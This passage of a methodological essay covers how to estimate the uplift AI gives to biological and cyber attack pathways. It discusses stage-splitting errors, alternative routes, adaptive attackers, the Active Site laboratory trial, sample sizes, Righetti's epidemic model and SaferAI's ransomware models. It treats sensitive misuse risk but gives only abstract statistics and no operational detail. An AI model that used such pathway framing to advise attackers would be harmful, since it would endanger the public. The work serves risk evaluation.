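Mueller could make some of the same replies. He considers other routes, such as receiving a bomb from a friendly state or stealing a finished one, and judges them even harder. Many of the 20 obstacles also involve the risk of being caught, which arises again with each new accomplice or border crossing, and having escaped notice so far gives only limited protection. A short list has its own weakness, since a single figure such as Bunn's 40% covers a great deal of work that an estimator may not have thought about. The objection is therefore strongest against giving every hurdle the same middling odds, and much weaker against listing the hurdles.

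A long list can also make an estimate too high if its entries are alternative routes. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes this as the mirror image of the multiple-stage fallacy. Twenty independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 64% chance that at least one works. If all 20 require the same scarce skill, the true figure could be close to 5%.

### Splitting a stage without adding uplift

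Dividing a pathway into more stages doesn't change the total uplift if the smaller stages are given suitably higher probabilities of completion. Suppose 25% of people complete a stage without AI and 36% complete it with AI, an uplift ratio of 1.44. An evaluator could split this stage into two equal halves, each with a completion probability of 0.5 without AI and 0.6 with it. Each half then has a ratio of 1.2, and multiplying the two ratios still gives 1.44.

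It is a mistake to split the stage and apply the full 1.44 uplift to each half. Each half then rises from 0.5 to 0.72, the two together rise from 0.25 to 0.52, and the uplift appears to be 2.07. This can easily happen when one team lists the stages and another runs the tests. If a single test covers both halves but the list has a line for each, someone may enter the result twice. The mistake becomes obvious when the stage is split into enough parts. With four equal parts, each has a baseline of 0.71, and multiplying that by 1.44 gives a probability above 1.

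Using test scores as probabilities can lead to a similar error, because scores need not rise when tasks get smaller. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*, divides biological misuse into five steps. To demonstrate the method, Walsh takes the scores that experts gave to written answers in an OpenAI study, treats them as the probabilities of success at each step, and multiplies them together. With a notional 100,000 deaths from a successful attack, the expected death toll is 500 using the scores of participants with internet access alone and 1,700 using those of participants who also had a chatbot, a ratio of 3.4. If the study had set ten smaller tasks and participants had scored equally well on them, the same method would have given 2.5 and 29 deaths, a ratio of 11.6. An answer that earns six marks out of ten for a whole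 task may well earn six out of ten for each half, whereas the probability of completing half a stage is normally higher than that of completing all of it. Walsh acknowledges that planning and execution differ, but this problem would remain even if they did not.

A threshold for individual stages creates the opposite problem. If the limit is an uplift ratio of 1.3 at any stage, a stage with a ratio of 1.44 exceeds it, but dividing that stage into two with ratios of 1.2 each puts both under the limit. Whoever sets such a threshold also has to specify the stage boundaries.

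### Alternative routes

Multiplying the probabilities of success at each stage assumes that every stage is necessary. Bunn avoids this assumption for the first stage by allowing four ways of obtaining a weapon or material: theft by outsiders (20% chance of success), theft by insiders (30%), purchase on a black market (20%) and a gift from a state (5%). Each attempt uses one of these, and Bunn assigns each a fixed share of attempts, so the overall 20% for the stage is an average weighted by those shares.

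The same four numbers give very different results under other assumptions about how a group uses the routes. The table shows the chance of obtaining a weapon or material under three assumptions, before and after better security makes insider theft impossible.

| How the group uses the routes | All four open | Insider theft impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one in Bunn's fixed proportions | 20% | 11% |
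| Always picks the most promising | 30% | 20% |
| Tries all four in turn, if necessary | 57% | 39% |

The first row overstates the benefit of better security because it assumes that groups keep attempting insider theft after it becomes impossible. The last row assumes that the routes are independent and that a failure doesn't lead to arrest.

Uplift depends on the same assumptions. If an AI system raised the chance that a black-market purchase would succeed from 20% to 29%, a test of that route would show an uplift ratio of 1.45. But a group that always picks the most promising route would gain nothing, because theft by insiders would still have a 30% chance. The group would switch to the black market and begin to gain only once the chance of success there passed 30%.

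AI can also change which steps a pathway has. Walsh assumes that the steps are the same with and without AI, reasoning that AI tools in 2024 could not reliably replace a step or make a later one unnecessary. That assumption is out of date for cyberattacks, because Claude Mythos Preview has completed an entire simulated attack on a corporate network. An evaluator of a cyber pathway may need one list of steps for a person advised by a model and another for a model that does most of the work itself.

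### Attackers who adapt

Bunn expects terrorists to choose the method they think most likely to work, and to make fewer attempts if their prospects look poor. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that defenders cannot reliably capture such behaviour in a probability based on their own knowledge. They criticize a method that the US Department of Homeland Security adopted from engineering, which multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by its consequences. Unlike earthquakes, terrorists can react to an estimate. If they learn which attacks it ranks as most likely, they can avoid those because they expect the defender to be ready for them.

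The method can also fail if the estimates stay secret. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, so a standard analysis predicts B and assigns all the defences to it. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is then a 60% chance that the attacker uses B and a 40% chance that the attacker learns B would fail and turns to A. With Brown and Cox's assumed casualty figures, dividing the defences between the two targets saves an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 for defending B alone.

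In the example, the attacker's overall chance of success rises from 60% to 72%, although neither attack becomes easier. An AI system that helped someone choose between routes could provide uplift in the same way, and a trial that assigned every participant the same route would not detect it.

Another example shows why an evaluator has to specify the actor. In invented records of past attacks, type B was easier than type A for both elite and ordinary attackers. The elite succeeded 91% of the time with B and 50% with A, while the ordinary attackers succeeded 10% of the time with B and 5% with A. Overall, however, A succeeded 46% of the time and B only 11%, because the elite had carried out most of the A attacks and very few of the B attacks. A defender who saw only the overall rates would strengthen the defences against A, which would push both groups towards the attack they are better at.

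Brown and Cox had criticised work by Ezell and colleagues. Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove that other methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox answered, in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), that analysts cannot consider knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right about the logic, but their toy examples are invented, so they cannot show how often the method misleads in practice.

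Brown and Cox's criticism affects some inputs more than others. The probability that someone attempts an attack, or chooses a particular route, depends heavily on what that person knows. The chance that a given kind of person completes an assigned task depends on it much less, and evaluators can measure that chance in a trial. So they can keep the measured stage probabilities and calculate the result separately for each route an actor might plausibly choose. Brown and Cox recommend that defenders who don't know what the attacker knows choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. An evaluator following the same principle would compare the highest of the route results with the threshold.

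### What to record before testing

Evaluators should record five choices with any estimate for a pathway: the actor, the actor's starting resources, the end point, the stage boundaries and the routes. Righetti sorts actors in biological threats into five levels. The lowest is a group of one to five people with no more than an undergraduate degree, and the highest is a world-class team that probably has state support. The two lowest levels have the same group size and budget, between $10,000 and $1 million, but differ in training and in possible access to a university facility, so a budget alone doesn't identify the actor.

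End points vary just as much. Walsh's chain ends when the actor deploys the weapon, whatever the consequences. Righetti counts only an epidemic that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. A later end point lowers the baseline, but it leaves the uplift ratio unchanged if AI makes no difference to the added stages. Two assessments can therefore have the same ratio but very different expected numbers of attacks. Bunn's model gives a probability of 5.6% for one attempt, 3.4% for a year and 29% for a decade, so the record should also specify which of these a probability refers to.

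For each stage, the evaluator needs to define an observable condition for completion and note which test covers the stage, to avoid counting one result twice. The evaluator should also record which routes the estimate includes, why it excludes the others, and whether the actor can switch routes after a failure.

Evaluators should make these choices before they see any results, because someone who already knows the answer they want can usually reach it by adding stages or routes. They should also set the threshold in advance. Before building the model, Kaufman decided what probability of revival would justify signing up to be frozen, and did not sign up when the estimate fell below it.

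## Measuring uplift at each stage and over the whole pathway

An evaluator who has chosen the actor, the stages and the end point can measure uplift in two ways. The evaluator can have people attempt a harmless stand-in for the whole pathway, with and without AI, and count how many finish. This measures end-to-end uplift directly, but few people finish a hard pathway, so the result depends on a handful of successes. The evaluator can also test the stages separately. More people succeed at a single stage, so the success rates are more reliable, but the evaluator then has to combine them to estimate uplift over the whole pathway. The largest public laboratory trial of AI assistance allows both measurements on the same people, and the results differ in direction.

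### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues ran the trial from June to August 2025, mostly at the research nonprofit Active Site, and published it in February 2026. They recruited 153 people, mainly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory skills. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

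The trial had five tasks: accurate pipetting, cell culture (keeping human cells alive over several generations), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), production of a harmless virus, and measurement of RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the core series, which stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three as their main outcome.

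Four people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The uplift ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants can substantially change a result based on so few successes.

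The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, with success rates of 82% against 78% for pipetting, 69% against 55% for cell culture, 18% against 12% for virus production and 10% against 7% for RNA measurement. It did worse on cloning, at 16% against 18%. None of these differences was statistically significant among all participants, although the one for cell culture came close. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the cell culture rates were 80% and 63%. That difference was significant, but the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. AI users also completed cell culture about six days sooner on average.

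Hong and colleagues then divided the four tasks that followed pipetting into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all except the last step of cloning. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the pooled results of all five tasks, and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

AI seems to have helped a little at almost every stage, as the compounding view describes, but the estimated uplift over the core sequence is smaller than compounding would produce. If AI multiplied success by 1.42 at each of the three core tasks, end-to-end uplift would be 1.42³, or about 2.9, and 14 or 15 people in the AI group would have finished instead of four. The same statistical model gives a ratio of only 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that the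 ratio is above 1. The 2.9 figure is above both this interval and the one for the observed ratio.

The modelled 1.32 is higher than the observed 0.79 because the model uses results from every task to estimate the effect on each one. That is reasonable if AI helps in similar ways across tasks, but someone who holds the bottleneck view could object that help with cell culture is weak evidence about help with cloning.

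### Why the task ratios do not multiply

Multiplying the ratios for the separate tasks to get 2.9 is invalid, because those ratios compare everyone in each group, while the product rule requires the probability of completing each task given success at the earlier ones. The mismatch between 2.9 and the results therefore does not refute the compounding view.

The trial required participants to pass cell culture before attempting virus production. The table gives both kinds of ratio, calculated from the reported results. It lists cloning last, although participants could work on it in parallel. A different order would change the individual ratios in the last column but not their product.

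| Task | Internet alone (76 people) | With AI (77 people) | Ratio among everyone | Ratio among those who passed the tasks above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 42 passed | 53 passed | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Virus production | 9 passed | 14 passed | 1.54 | 1.23 |
| Cloning | 14 passed | 12 passed | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Product of the three ratios | | | 1.62 | 0.79 |
| All three tasks | 5 passed | 4 passed | 0.79 | |

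The ratio of 1.54 for virus production already includes the help with cell culture, because more people in the AI group got far enough to try it. Multiplying 1.54 by the cell culture ratio of 1.25 counts that help twice. Among people who had passed cell culture, the ratio for virus production was 1.23. The conditional ratios in the last column multiply to 0.79, the observed result. The pooled estimate of 1.42 has the same flaw as the ratios in the other column, since it summarises success among all participants.

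The step counts are cumulative too. Suppose 60 of 100 people start a task without AI and 80 of 100 start it with AI, and half of each group then passes each of two further steps. The counts are 60, 30 and 15 without AI, and 80, 40 and 20 with it. The AI group's count is 1.33 times the other group's at all three points, although AI helped only with starting. Multiplying the three ratios would give 2.37, which counts the same lead three times. An early lead in the trial could also carry through many later steps, so 21 favourable results out of 22 are much weaker evidence than 21 separate successes.

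Also, an intermediate result counts as a stage only if everyone must reach it to finish. For virus production, the researchers set a milestone and a criterion for success. They lowered the criterion after the trial, but before they knew who was in which group. In the AI group, 10 people reached the milestone but 14 succeeded, so at least four succeeded without it. An evaluator who treated the milestone as a required stage would get the wrong answer.

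The results also show that success on one task was correlated with success on the others. If the tasks had been independent, their separate pass rates would imply about one finisher in the internet group and one or two in the AI group, but there were five and four. The rule about cell culture explains part of the excess. Allowing for it raises the expected numbers to only about 1.7 and 2.2, and differences in skill or early dropouts may explain the rest. Because there were so few finishers, the size of this effect is less certain than its direction.

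### Conditional rates and the people behind them

Multiplying the conditional ratios gives the correct ratio for the whole pathway, but the individual ratios do not measure how much AI helps at a given stage. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but they may no longer be comparable once some people have failed a stage.

Suppose two groups of 100 people, each half skilled, attempt a two-stage pathway, one group without AI and the other with it. Without AI, only the 50 skilled people pass the first stage, and 30 of them pass the second. With AI, everyone passes the first stage. AI doesn't change the difficulty of the second stage, so 30 skilled people still pass it, along with five of the 50 unskilled people. The conditional pass rate at the second stage falls from 60% to 35%, a ratio of 0.583, although AI made nobody worse at that stage. Because the first-stage pass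 rate doubles, end-to-end uplift is still 2 × 0.583, or about 1.17.

Something similar may have happened in cloning. Reaching the milestone required one of two products, nearly correct, while success required both without errors. In the AI group, 12 of the 22 people who reached the milestone succeeded, compared with 14 of 18 in the internet group. AI may have helped weaker participants reach the milestone, or given participants bad advice afterwards, but the numbers are small enough that chance could also explain the difference.

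*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that provides a small example of conditional rates. Ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day task, five using the internet alone and five also using ChatGPT o1. On the first attempt, the numbers still succeeding after each day were four, one and one in the internet group, and five, three and three in the AI group. Among those still succeeding at the start of each day, the AI group's success rate was 1.25, 2.4 and 1 times the internet group's. These ratios multiply to 3, which matches the overall result of three successes against one. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in favour of the AI group about one time in four.

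Participants who failed could try again. After two attempts, four of five people with AI had completed all three days, compared with three of five without it, so the ratio of completion rates fell from 3 to 1.33. A final laboratory test confirmed the product for only three of the people with AI and two of those without it. Retries normally shrink uplift, but an expert also advised people who were stuck, so the second attempt did not measure the effect of AI alone.

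Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a task into segments that every participant attempts, including those who failed the previous one. This keeps everyone in the comparison, so AI's help can be measured fairly at every stage, and enough people reach the later stages to test them. The results are stand-alone success rates, and multiplying these does not give the correct rate for the whole pathway if the stages are dependent. An evaluator should therefore also record which segments each person passed. These records provide the stand-alone rates, the conditional rates and an estimate of the dependence between stages.

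### What the trial can settle

Hong and colleagues chose the size of their trial by assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core sequence without AI and 40.4% with it. They assumed rates without AI of 53% for cell culture, 58.5% for cloning and 42% for virus production. The actual rates were 55%, 18% and 12%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which here means a rise from 6.6% to 12.3%. It had a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, a rise to 17.4%. The trial could easily have missed a near doubling, although its results make a much larger effect unlikely.

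Outside forecasters had also expected more. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecasts for the core sequence were 12% without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, while virologists gave 30% and 40%. Yet the virologists' medians imply the smallest uplift ratio, 1.33, compared with 2 for the superforecasters and 2.25 for the whole sample, though a ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individuals believed. A group can therefore badly misjudge how often novices succeed and still expect only modest uplift, which is a reason to ask experts for both rates and not just the ratio.

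The results support the bottleneck view to some extent. In the AI group, 11 more people passed cell culture and five more produced virus, but one fewer completed the sequence. AI helped most clearly with cell culture, which more than half of the participants could manage without it. But the obstacles differed somewhat from those that Peppin and colleagues' account would predict. Cell culture depends on tacit knowledge, such as manual technique and visual judgement. In cloning, the models often gave incorrect designs and recommended the wrong materials, so poor information was part of the problem.

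A supporter of the compounding view can reply that eight weeks may be too short for early progress to turn into finished work, and that participants did not use the models well. For example, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model might have helped them diagnose a problem from a photograph. Righetti, a co-author of the trial, argues in a post for METR (2026) that people may need time to learn to use AI, so trials could underestimate its effect outside the laboratory. This is plausible, but Hong and colleagues found no significant link between heavier use of the models and success at cell culture, which is some evidence against it.

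The trial also covers only part of a pathway. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to use what they made in one task to complete the next. Adding the missing stages would lower the completion rate in both groups. Connecting the tasks could change the uplift ratio in either direction, because an early mistake would affect later tasks, and AI might help people find the mistake or might have caused it.

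Parry and colleagues tried to connect the laboratory results to the whole pathway. They asked forecasters to imagine a future trial in which 25% of people completed the core tasks with AI and 5% without it. The median forecast probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold difference in completion rates slightly more than doubled the forecast risk. One reason may be that the forecasts included accidental releases, which novices' laboratory skills may hardly affect. Learning the actual laboratory results changed the risk forecasts only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

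### Finding where people failed

Even when the overall success rate is certain, it can be hard to tell which stage caused the failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, examined one part of cloning in the AI group. Participants had to make a design choice on a computer before starting the laboratory work. According to the original records, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials requested the correct ones, but only 12 of those 56 (21%) eventually succeeded. Most of the failures therefore seemed to happen in the laboratory work.

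The participants' notebooks suggested otherwise, because many people had requested several options, including the correct one, and then used the wrong one. In their final attempts, only 29 of the 60 participants used a combination and a method that could have worked. By this count, the success rate was 48% instead of 93% at the design stage, and 41% instead of 21% at the laboratory stage. Both pairs of rates multiply to 20%, the share of participants who succeeded.

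The correction raises the estimated headroom at the design stage from 1.07 to 2.07, so perfect advice on the design might have doubled the number of successes. This assumes that the people who chose wrongly would have done as well in the laboratory as those who chose correctly, and Rodriguez, Mak and Admans acknowledge that nobody can determine this from the data. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back in 2025, but this was a test of the models' advice, not of people in a laboratory. The counts also cover only the AI group, so they can't be used to calculate an uplift ratio.

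### How many people a test needs

The number of participants a trial needs depends on the success rates it compares. If p is the chance of success without AI and q the chance with it, the number of people in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

The factor of 7.85 comes from two common requirements. The trial should have an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power), and it should use a two-sided 5% test, which gives a false positive in one of 20 cases where there is no effect. The table applies the formula to several examples.

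| What the trial measures | Without AI | With AI | Uplift ratio | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stage of middling difficulty | 50% | 60% | 1.2 | 390 |
| A hard stage | 5% | 6% | 1.2 | 8,200 |
| All of pathway B, independent stages | 3.13% | 7.78% | 2.49 | 370 |
| The Active Site core sequence, if AI doubled success | 6.6% | 13.2% | 2 | 320 |
| A rarely completed pathway | 1% | 2% | 2 | 2,300 |
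| A very rarely completed pathway | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2 | 23,500 |
| A rarely completed pathway, with very large uplift | 1% | 20% | 20 | 40 |

Detecting the same uplift ratio of 1.2 takes about 21 times as many people at the hard stage as at the middling one. On the bottleneck view, then, modest uplift is hardest to measure at the stage that matters most. Testing an easier stage can give a more precise result, but that result does not settle what happens at the bottleneck.

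Pathway B, the earlier example with five stages at 50% each, is more encouraging. If the stages are independent and AI raises each success rate to 60%, a trial of the whole pathway needs slightly fewer people than a trial of one stage, because the gains compound into a much larger relative increase in success. A whole-pathway trial also avoids having to combine results from separate stages. The sample-size advantage disappears when success is very rare. To detect a doubling, the number of people needed per group is roughly 24 divided by the baseline success rate, or 2,400 at 1% and 24,000 at 0.1%. No laboratory trial has been nearly that large.

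Romero-Severson and colleagues advise evaluators to choose a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, because it leaves the most room for improvement. This works well for detecting large uplift. About 40 people per group would be enough to detect a rise in the success rate from 1% to 20%. A trial of that size would probably miss a rise from 1% to 2%, so a negative result would be little evidence against the modest gains that could compound across stages. Evaluators looking for those gains at single stages should prefer tasks that perhaps half of the participants can complete without AI.

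They also argue that uplift studies should not aim for statistical power at all, because people and circumstances vary too much, and should instead record in detail how participants use AI and where they go wrong. The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis is a good example of what can be learned from such records. But a developer with a numerical threshold still has to decide whether a model exceeds it, and five people per group are too few to determine that. Measuring time, attempts or partial progress is a compromise, since these outcomes provide information about people who never finish. In the Active Site trial, they showed a clearer advantage for AI than the completion rate did, although they are less direct evidence about the chance of completing a pathway.

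### Tests on a screen

Studies done on a computer are cheaper, need no laboratory, and have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and several universities, tested novices on eight sets of biology problems. Ten people without a science or engineering background answered questions over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each, either with AI or with the internet alone. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts who used only the internet on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores.

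Part of the gap between the ratio of 4.16 in the screen-based study and 1.42 in the laboratory comes from headroom, since a lower baseline leaves more room for improvement. According to the critical post *Novice Uplift?*, accuracy in the screen-based study rose from about 5% to 17%. (Those rounded rates give a ratio of about 3.4.) A baseline of 5% allows a ratio of up to 20, while the cell culture task's baseline of 55% limited its ratio to 1.81. Headroom does not explain the cloning result, where the observed ratio was 0.85 although a ratio of more than 5 was possible. The gap is not due to newer models, because both studies used models from around the middle of 2025.

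The studies also measured different things. A correct answer to a biology question removes at most one obstacle to completing a laboratory task, and a novice still has to recognise that the answer is correct and put it into practice. Even in on-screen tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that AI systems working alone often outscored the novices using them. A model's score alone can therefore overestimate what its users will achieve today, and may be a better guide to what they could achieve with more practice.

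The 4.16 figure is best treated as evidence about stages that consist of finding and applying information. Using it as the uplift ratio for every stage of a biological pathway would assume that AI helps as much with laboratory work as with answering questions, contrary to what Active Site's trial found. The same caution applies to Anthropic's planning trials of its own models, because participants write plans and do no laboratory work.

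### Keeping the measurements current

No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with 2026 models. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine laboratory tasks, but it tests whether AI agents can interpret experimental data and involves no people working in a laboratory. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core sequence in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts may be too low if better design advice removes a real obstacle to cloning, but the improvement could be small if most people would still fail in the laboratory.

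Righetti reports that four new frontier models appeared while the Active Site trial was running, and that preparing the trial took four people more than a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some leading biology benchmarks, and adding another model to a trial costs relatively little once the participants are in place. The METR post therefore proposes a trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests developers run on each new model still predict what people can do. Because of the gap between trials, a developer might discover too late that a model gives more uplift than the quick tests suggested. Righetti considers this tolerable only if misuse is unlikely in the meantime and the developer can still strengthen the safeguards, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the model's weights.

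## Combining stage estimates into a whole-pathway estimate

The Active Site trial tested only laboratory work. Turning such a result into a chance of real harm requires estimating the stages that no trial can cover, such as how many people would attempt an attack, and combining them with the measured ones. Two published studies do this and disclose their inputs. Righetti's study covers epidemic terrorism by very small groups, and one by the organisation SaferAI covers nine kinds of cyberattack.

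### Six parameters and three groups

Righetti estimates expected deaths per year by multiplying six parameters. The first three are the number of people with the training and money to try, the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, and the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside it. Their product is the number of people able to do the technical work. The fourth parameter is the share who would try in a given year, and the fifth is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. Multiplying by these two gives the yearly chance of such an epidemic. Multiplying that chance by the sixth parameter, the number of deaths in such an epidemic, gives expected deaths per year.

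Righetti estimates the parameters separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else. The table gives the central values for the first five parameters, with an arrow showing any change in the AI scenario. The last two rows are products of the rows above them.

| | Doctorate | Bachelor's degree | Everyone else |
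|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would also succeed outside it | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that a release causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| People able to do the technical work | 20,000 → 40,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
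| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

Across the groups, the number of able people rises from 124,000 to 1.1 million and the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.16% to 1.14%. Righetti's own totals come from simulations over whole ranges of values, so they differ a little: 89,000 to 981,000 people, and 0.15% to 1.05%. (Anyone who repeats the calculation should know that Righetti labels the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but uses it as a success rate.)

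Some rows have much stronger evidence behind them than others. Righetti estimates the number of people by scaling US statistics on degrees and wealth up to the world. The estimate of the share who would try is based on much looser comparisons, for example with attempts to assassinate US presidents and with the roughly two past attackers who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one.

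### Why the risk rises less than the number of able people

In Righetti's simulations the number of able people rises elevenfold, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. The groups account for the difference. Without AI, doctorate holders are about 16% of the able people but contribute 74% of the risk, because Righetti assumes that they are ten to 30 times as likely to try as the others. AI only doubles the number of able people in that group. The ratio for the total risk is the average of the three groups' ratios, weighted by each group's share of the baseline risk:

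0.74 × 2 + 0.19 × 22 + 0.06 × 20 ≈ 7

The factor of 22 for people with a bachelor's degree is an elevenfold rise in laboratory success multiplied by a doubling of the share who try. Most of the newly capable people belong to groups that contributed little risk before, so they add less to the total risk than would be expected from their number.

A trial could check only a small part of this. Righetti defines the scenario by two test results: AI raises the share of bachelor's degree holders who complete a laboratory task in three months by 10 percentage points, and a panel of judges rates the attack plans they write with AI as satisfactory. The first result justifies changing one cell of the table from 1% to 11%, which alone would multiply the total risk by 2.9. Righetti also assumes that AI would help the other two groups in the laboratory, which raises the multiplier to 4.2. The increase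 from 4.2 to 7 comes from doubling the share of people without a doctorate who would try, which a trial of volunteers cannot test.

Even the measured change may be too large. Righetti estimates that about a third of would-be attackers who put in a month of work would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. In the survey Righetti uses, the median respondent gave someone with a bachelor's degree a 0.8% chance of success after three months and 7% after a year, so the few who persist for at least a year account for 63% of the predicted successes. If only a third of attackers work for the three months the trial lasts, a gain of 10 percentage points among them adds little more than 3 points for the whole group. The true figure would be higher if AI helped longer efforts more, shortened the work, or kept people from giving up.

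### The parameter that did not move

The scenario includes an AI system that helps with the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, yet Righetti leaves the success rate for that stage unchanged because success at the two stages is correlated. Without AI, the 1% of bachelor's degree holders who succeed in the laboratory are unusually capable or persistent. The 11% who succeed with AI include many who would probably do worse at the next stage without its help. Righetti assumes that their lower unaided success rate roughly cancels out the help that AI gives with the practical obstacles.

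Several reviewers of an early draft pointed out the correlation. To keep the model simple, Righetti adjusted the estimate by judgement instead of adding a correlation to the formula. The size of the adjustment is unclear because the text and tables differ. In the text, Righetti estimates that about 20% of novices in general would overcome the practical obstacles and raises this to 50% for those who have already succeeded in the laboratory, but the tables use 26%. With 50% in both cases, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.2% to almost 2%, a ratio of 9.8 instead of 7.

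Uplift can also affect the severity of harm as well as its probability. In a further scenario, AI also helps identify more dangerous viruses. The number of able people stays the same, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 a year to 52,000 because the epidemics are worse. An evaluator who measured only the chance of completing the pathway would report a further uplift ratio of 1.24 and miss most of the increase in harm.

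### The ranges around the results

Righetti calculates the ranges with Monte Carlo simulation. Each of the 100,000 runs draws a random value for each parameter from the range the estimator considers plausible, then multiplies the values. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. The 90% interval for the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 12.75% with it. For expected deaths per year, the interval is 146 to 35,000 without AI and about 1,200 to 305,000 with it.

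The overlap between the intervals with and without AI does not mean that AI might make no difference, because both calculations share several unknowns and an error in one of these moves both results together. One such unknown is the chance that a release causes an epidemic. Righetti estimates it by multiplying 40%, 50% and 80%, which gives 16%, and then rounds this to about 20%. The rounding raises the estimated risk by a quarter in both cases and leaves their ratio unchanged. A model of this kind can therefore estimate uplift more reliably than it estimates the risk itself.

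Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own values. Their medians put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it, and expected deaths at 2,000 and 8,000. They had read Righetti's estimates first, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. Some individuals' 90% intervals did not overlap. With AI, the six subject experts' medians rise by a smaller ratio at each later stage: from 75,000 to 350,000 able people (a ratio of 4.7), from 0.2% to 0.6% for an epidemic (3), and from 5,000 to 7,000 expected deaths (1.4). Ratios of medians are only a rough guide, but these experts evidently did not expect the full gain in ability to carry through to epidemics and deaths.

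### SaferAI's nine cyber models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI's report of December 2025, models scenarios from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms without AI, SaferAI assumes that ten groups each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per success. Multiplying these gives roughly $102 million in damage a year.

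The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of success at each stage. SaferAI divides an attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics. A tactic counts as a stage if failing at it would end the attack. The baseline estimates come from industry and government statistics, mostly from before attackers used AI widely, and a specialist reviewed each model. In a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain that they estimate the likelihood of success at each stage because they think likelihood may suit more kinds of risk than cost, which the Google DeepMind framework concentrates on.

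To account for AI, SaferAI asked estimators how likely an attacker is to complete a given stage if a model can solve a particular benchmark task. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which uses flaws in real software. Nine human specialists answered for the ransomware scenario in two rounds, with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered in the roles of five different specialists, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

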